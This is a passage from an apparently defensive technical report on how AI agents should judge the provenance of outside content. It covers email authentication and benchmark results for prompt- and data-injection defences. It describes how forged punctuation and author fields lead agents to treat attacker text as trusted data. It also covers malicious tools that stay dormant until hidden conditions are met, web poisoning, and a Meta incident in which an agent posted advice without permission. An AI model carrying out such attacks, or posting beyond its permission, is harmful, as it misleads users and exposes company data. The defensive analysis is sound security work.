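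The defence performed strongly on the benchmarks it was trained for. On ToolSafe, which tests whether single tool calls are safe, it missed one unsafe call and blocked five safe ones. On AgentDojo, 0.28% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 85.4% of tasks under attack, about two percentage points more than with the best competing defence. It did less well at spotting malicious add-ons for agents. In one test, it missed about 17% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

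These figures do not yet show that a network can learn to judge provenance in general. Yan and colleagues trained a separate version for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed to fool PROVISO. For AgentDojo, they ran two complete attempts at each task in a copy of the environment and let the network choose between them. A company can't rehearse a real bank transfer that way unless it has a realistic simulation. In the AgentDojo test, outside content also entered the network as part of each attempt, without its own marker, so the low attack rate is little evidence that the markers work. On ToolSafe, some of the network's input was summaries written by another language model, so an error in a summary could affect the decision.

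### Three judges who may share a mistake

A company might try to make model judgements more reliable by asking three models and taking the majority view. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

so the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases and the two extra judges contribute nothing. Most panels probably fall somewhere between. If the judges act as one in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the error rate is (0.1 + 0.028) / 2, or 6.4%.

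The judges may agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that they are right. Three judges with this error rate would disagree in 27% of cases if their errors were independent, and never if they shared every mistake. A panel that is nearly always unanimous may therefore be no more reliable than a single judge. The company can check by testing the panel on cases with known answers and counting how often each pair of judges is wrong about the same case. If their errors were independent, this would happen in only 1% of cases for each pair.

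Models can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar material or are reading the same false document. SecInfer, one defence in the ToolFence comparison, combines several answers that one model gives under different instructions. With five answers from Qwen3-max, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 3.1%. But on the long AgentLAB tasks, half the attacks still succeeded. The test did not measure how often the five answers failed together, but all five could draw on the same planted records.

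A different kind of check is likely to help more than adding another model as a judge. Three models that read the emailed invoice may all find it convincing, but one call to the supplier on a number already on file could show that it is forged. Simple code can also help. In the *EIO-Agents* evaluations, it rejected quotations that the panel had invented.

### When a person passes the text on

Model text can also cause harm even when the agent makes no consequential tool call. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity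 rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

The agent did not need special access, because an employee with access acted on what it wrote. A runtime that checks only the agent's tool calls might have stopped the unauthorised post, but it would not have checked the change the employee made afterwards. Labelling the answer as unchecked model text might have prompted more caution. A more dependable safeguard would be to test the change before applying it to the live system, to find out who would be able to see the data.

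## How far can content from outside be trusted?

An agent can rely on outside content for a particular claim only if someone has established who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether the sender knows the facts, and whether the claim is true now. A single trust level merges these four answers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents' trust in their inputs relates to their permissions, sets levels by origin, with a company's own knowledge base above the open internet and unverified third parties at the bottom. These levels are a sensible default, but they mostly reflect who sent the content. A three-year-old note in the knowledge base may be a worse guide to a supplier's bank account than an email the supplier sent this morning.

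For the emailed March invoice (E2), the four questions have different answers.

| Question | What helps to answer it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Email authentication ties the message to a domain | Which person wrote it |
| Did anyone alter it on the way? | The sending domain's signature covers the message | Changes made before the server signed it |
| Does the sender know? | Nothing in the email itself | Whether this sender is in a position to know this fact |
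| Is it true now? | A fresh enquiry | Anything that changes after the enquiry |

A sender may know whether some of its claims are true but not others. A supplier knows its own bank account number better than anyone else, but it knows only that it sent the goods, not whether they arrived. A runtime could therefore accept a well-authenticated supplier as a source for its account number and still require a delivery record from someone else.

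### What email authentication shows

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's mail server signs the message and the domain publishes the matching public key. The receiving server fetches the key and checks the signature. An attacker can still sign with his own domain while showing the supplier's address to the reader. A companion standard, DMARC, requires the domain in the visible "From" address to match a domain that passed DKIM or a separate check on the sending server. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

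Even if E2 passes both checks for the domain the company has on file, the account number could still be false. An attacker who has taken over the bookkeeper's mailbox can send mail through the supplier's real server, which signs it as usual. The bookkeeper may also have pasted in the wrong number. Mail from a lookalike domain passes the checks too, since it is authenticated for that domain, but the runtime can catch it by comparing the domain with the one on file.

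A failed check is also ambiguous, because a mailing list that adds a footer to a message can break a genuine signature. The runtime should therefore store the result as a separate field and leave E2's trust level at external.

The runtime must also get the authentication result directly from the company's own mail server, because anyone can write "this message passed authentication" in an email, and a model may treat the claim as true.

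### When a model takes content for metadata

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that exploit this confusion. It divides what a tool returns into trusted data D_T, which the tool or service generates, and untrusted data D_U, which an outsider can write. In an email, the message identifier and sender field belong to D_T, while the subject and body belong to D_U. Both reach the model in one tool result, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends.

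An attacker can write text in the body that imitates this punctuation, so that the model sees a second email from a different sender. If D_A is the attacker's text, I the instructions and F the model, the two kinds of attack are:

Instruction injection: F(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ F(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

Data injection: F(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ F(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

In both instruction injection and data injection, the attacker writes only in the untrusted part. Instruction injection makes the model treat this text as a command. In data injection, the model treats the text as fact supplied by the tool and continues with the user's task, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect the attack.

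A program that reads the same tool result follows exact rules about punctuation, so it would treat imitation punctuation as ordinary text. The model often accepted the imitations as real, so the usual precaution of marking special characters as text did not stop the attack.

Choi and colleagues showed the problem in working products. A planted product review led three web agents to click "Buy Now" when they meant to click "Read More". For three coding agents, a forged author line made a stranger's comment look like advice from a project maintainer, and a forged tool record made it look as if the agent had already reviewed some code.

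The sender field is trusted here in the sense that the body's author cannot write in it directly, but whether the address is genuine still depends on email authentication.

### What the tests measured

The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on short questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3 to 43.3% of attempts on data in JSON, a common structured format, and in 33.3 to 100% of attempts on web-page data.

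They then added 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2 with several defences.

| Defence | Data injection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| A classifier screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| A second model checks whether actions fit the request | 45.4% |
| The agent plans before reading data | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, separate models only | 25.0% |
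| CaMeL, normal data tracking | 23.1% |
| Rules on tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict data tracking | 0% |

AgentDojo's 935 ordinary instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the same agents. This was mostly due to the model, since only 0.2% succeeded with no added defence. The comparison shows that resistance to planted commands did not carry over to forged facts. It is uneven, though, because the instruction attacks came from an existing benchmark, while the researchers wrote the data attacks for this study.

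The second model in the table raised concerns about 14 of the 108 attacks, but identified the real cause in only one. A person asked to review the other 13 would have received a misleading explanation.

CaMeL's result with normal tracking partly reflects a bug. When CaMeL's second model extracted a value from a tool result, the value lost its label, so the policy did not treat it as untrusted. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

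All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The attacker must also know how the agent formats its data. The security news site The Hacker News reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works, and that Choi said his team had not heard of any fix. Nobody had publicly reported the attack being used outside research.

### Why the runtime should keep the labels

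If the runtime writes "sender: external" into the prompt, that label is only text, and an attacker can write a fake one. The runtime should keep its labels where the model can't change them and outside text can't imitate them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts labels, and the code that passes them on, in the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

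Suppose E2's body contains what looks like a second email, in which the finance manager approves account B. The model's output may include this approval. But the mail tool's record shows one email from one sender, and the runtime has no approval on file, so it blocks that payment. This check works only if the runtime looks up the approval itself instead of relying on the model's output.

Approval screens should also draw on these records. In the web-agent tests, Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm a click but did not identify the button. The coding agents showed the model's reasoning, which looked sensible but rested on the forged comment.

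Labels also need to be fine enough to distinguish text by different writers on the same site. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling web text by the site it came from, but a shop's description of a product and a stranger's review of it on the shop's site would then share a label. Either the shop's page has to expose them as separate fields, or the runtime has to treat both as untrusted.

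Making prompt labels harder to imitate helps. Choi and colleagues added a random tag to each field name and told the model to trust only names with the right tag. The attack success rate fell to between 0 and 3.0% on the short JSON questions. In full agent tasks it fell only to 28.7%, because an attacker could add a fake transaction to a list and the agent would include it in the total without checking the tag. The agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, so the tags add protection while interfering little with normal work. Stripping punctuation from outside text also stopped most attacks, but it damaged web links and file paths that the agent needed.

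### False and outdated observations

An agent can read the metadata correctly and still believe a false statement. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents EnvTrustBench, which tests what agents do when something they read is plausible but stale, wrong or malicious. Every case includes a way to discover the truth. In one scenario, an agent must choose a ledger for a billing reconciliation. The current request, the register of ledgers and the company's policy all point to the current ledger, but according to a guidance note, the work still uses an archived one. The agent fails if it relies on the note and picks the archive.

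The benchmark has 55 cases from 11 scenarios. Fourteen combinations of model and agent runtime attempted each case five times, making 3,850 runs. The agent took the false path in 3,206 of them (83.3%). The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, took it in 55.3% of its runs, and the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, in 96.4%.

Even the best combination was inconsistent. It never took the false path in 25 runs about whether a database migration could go ahead, but took it in all 25 runs about the billing ledger. In one of the migration cases, a downloaded script contained a statement that the migration should proceed, and running it would have overwritten the agent's decision. The agent read the script without running it, treated it as evidence of what someone wanted to happen, and then checked the current approval records for permission.

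The 83.3% comes from cases that Sheng and colleagues describe as stress tests, so it does not estimate how often agents fail at work. They used each round's results to guide the next, which may have favoured cases that fool agents. They also report no matching runs without the false claim, so some of the failures may have had other causes.

They inspected the source code of four runtimes, Gemini CLI, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode. All four could restrict commands or ask for approval before running them, but none enforced a check on where the evidence behind a command came from or whether anything else supported it. OpenClaw advised the model to check facts that could change against a live source, but did not enforce this.

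Sometimes an observation is true when the agent makes it but outdated by the time the agent acts. *EnvOS* (2026) studies this by making one harmless change to the environment between the agent's check and its action. The paper tests whether giving the agent certain information at the moment of review prevents the mistake. It also cites STT-Arena, another benchmark with changing environments, where acting on outdated state was a dominant type of failure.

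Filtering outside text by relevance does not solve either problem. In *ATrust* (2026), the trusted content starts as the user's request, and at each step the system adds only the parts of a tool result that the task needs. It leaves out an email's greeting, for example. This should keep out many stray instructions while preserving useful information. But when the task is to pay an invoice, the filter would have to admit the account number, which is what a fraudster would change.

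### Signed documents and media

Outside content can be trusted somewhat more when its origin is authenticated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites signed documentation for a software interface and code changes from an authenticated maintainer. Either might justify a narrower label or a more permissive policy. The paper adds that authentication shows where content came from, not whether it is safe or correct, so a policy must authorise each exception and the runtime must keep checking the resulting actions.

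For a payment agent, signed documentation from the bank could be evidence of the correct format for a payment request, but not of which account belongs to the supplier. A maintainer's authenticated comment could support trying a fix in an isolated test environment, but running the same command on a live system would need more evidence. The runtime should take the maintainer's identity from the hosting service's author field, because the forged comments in the data injection study worked by imitating that field.

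C2PA, an industry standard for recording the history of media files, applies the same idea to photographs, video and documents. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, with a hash that ties the record to the content. If the supplier sends a photograph of the delivered boxes, the record could show which device took it and whether anyone edited it afterwards, but not whether the boxes belong to the March order or whether the scene was staged.

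A missing provenance record is also weak evidence that a file is fake, because many tools never create one and some services remove it when they resize or convert a file. A runtime that treated every unsigned photograph as fake would reject most of the genuine ones.

### Evidence from another organisation

A company can't inspect the systems of the organisations it deals with. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* gives the example of a customer's agent that asks a provider to renew a cloud service. The provider can authenticate the request, but it can't see what the customer's employee originally asked for or whether something the agent read changed the task. The customer could send its logs, but it controls them.

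The paper proposes an evidence envelope, a container for records about one action. A fixed manifest identifies the action, the organisations involved and what the evidence will be used for. Each organisation then adds its own signed statements and cannot overwrite anyone else's. In the renewal example, the customer would supply the employee's delegation and the provider would add its own record of what happened. If the two conflict, both stay in the envelope.

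The provider checks the envelope under its own policy and reaches one of four results: verified for this use, rejected, uncertain or escalated. It has to check whether the delegation was valid when the agent acted, since the delegation's status may have changed by the time someone inspects it. The design is a specification, and nobody has reported testing it.

Its main weakness is what the paper calls evidence laundering. A compromised system can invent an event, describe it in the correct format and sign it, and the result looks more reliable than an ordinary log. The remedy is to require evidence that the system does not control, such as a record from the other party or an independent observer. This fails if all the accepted sources collude, and the paper offers no technical solution for that.

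### Reputation

A good record is some reason to believe a source. If a supplier has sent 30 correct invoices, the next one is probably correct too. But those invoices are evidence about amounts and deliveries. If the supplier has never changed banks before, the invoices are very weak evidence that a message announcing a new account is genuine. Reputation therefore works better when the runtime tracks it separately for each kind of claim.

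A good reputation also makes a source worth attacking. Someone who takes over the supplier's mailbox inherits the record built by all 30 invoices, and a patient attacker can build a record through small honest transactions before attempting a large fraud. *Trust No Tool* (2026) studies software tools that behave in a similar way. Its benchmark, TRUST-Bench, contains 1,970 episodes in which a malicious tool gives plausible results while the agent explores and does harm only when hidden conditions are met. Each episode is paired with a safe version that looks similar. An agent cannot tell the two apart from past behaviour if the conditions have never been met, so the runtime still needs to check the final action even when the tool has a good record.

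### Corroboration and copied sources

On the open web, it is often hard to tell whether sources that agree are independent. Suppose an agent looks up the supplier's account number and finds account B on five pages. If four of them copied the fifth, a business directory that got the number from an anonymous edit, the five pages amount to one unreliable source.

The runtime can use lineage records to count the separate origins of content from inside the company, but web pages rarely come with such records. Shared mistakes, identical wording and publication dates can suggest copying, but pages without these signs may still share a source. When the origins are unknown, it is safest to count all the pages as one source.

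Attackers can also fake agreement between sources. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a "fake world" of poisoned search results and invented references, and argue that developers test agents for performance but not for scepticism. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), poisoning a few documents in a collection can systematically bias what an agent retrieves and concludes, even if the agent never follows a planted instruction.

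It is better to consult a source that got its information another way. Some banks can check whether the name on an account matches the intended payee. That check does not depend on the email or the directory, so it can expose an account in a stranger's name. However, a matching name does not show that the supplier wants its money sent to that account.

### Who chooses the roots of trust

Every chain of verification ends at something the company accepts without further proof, called a root of trust. For E2, the main one is the supplier's domain on file. For a C2PA record, it is a list of organisations whose certificates the checking software accepts. If someone adds the wrong domain or certificate issuer, later checks will pass for the wrong party.

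*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* leaves the choice to each organisation that relies on the evidence. This is reasonable because that organisation bears the loss. But a small firm will probably accept whatever list comes with its software. The paper warns that large providers may impose their own formats and that smaller organisations may lack the staff to verify evidence or settle disputes.

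A longer list of trusted roots admits more honest sources but gives attackers more organisations to compromise. Changes to the list should come from an authorised person. An email that asks the agent to accept a new certificate is a request from outside, even if it is signed with the old certificate. When a root has been compromised, the company needs a separate channel to replace it and should reconsider the decisions that relied on it.

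### Honest sources that cannot sign

Strict authentication burdens honest senders. A sole trader may have a badly configured domain, and a customer may send a photograph from an old phone. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, 10 of them forged. Authentication succeeds for 90% of the honest invoices and, because of hijacked mailboxes, for 20% of the forgeries. It therefore fails for 99 honest invoices and 8 forged ones.

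| | Honest | Forged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 891 | 2 | 893 |
| Fail | 99 | 8 | 107 |

About 93% of the invoices that fail the check are legitimate. Rejecting them all would stop eight forgeries, but it would also delay 99 legitimate payments and still let two forgeries through.

The company could instead investigate every invoice that gives a new account number, whether or not it passes authentication. If all 10 forgeries give new account numbers, and 20 honest suppliers have changed banks that month, the company would have 30 calls to make. It would examine every forgery, and a supplier that can't sign its emails would still get paid if its account had not changed. New suppliers would need a different check, because the company has no earlier account number to compare with theirs.

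### A genuine source that is wrong

Suppose the supplier really has moved to a new bank, but its bookkeeper typed the new account number incorrectly into the invoice template. The email comes from the right domain and nobody has altered it. The bookkeeper is the right person to ask, and the template is current. If the company calls to confirm, the bookkeeper may read the same wrong number from it. The runtime would then have good reason to raise the email's trust level, even though the account number is wrong.

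Only a check that does not depend on the template can reveal the mistake. Many account numbers contain check digits, which catch most typing errors. If the wrong number belongs to a real account, the bank may notice that the name doesn't match. The company could also send a small payment and ask the supplier to confirm from its bank statement that the money arrived.

These checks work because an account number has an observable effect outside the supplier's paperwork, but many facts have no such effect. If the supplier holds the only record of an agreed discount and that record is wrong, the runtime can label the invoice correctly and still pay the wrong amount.
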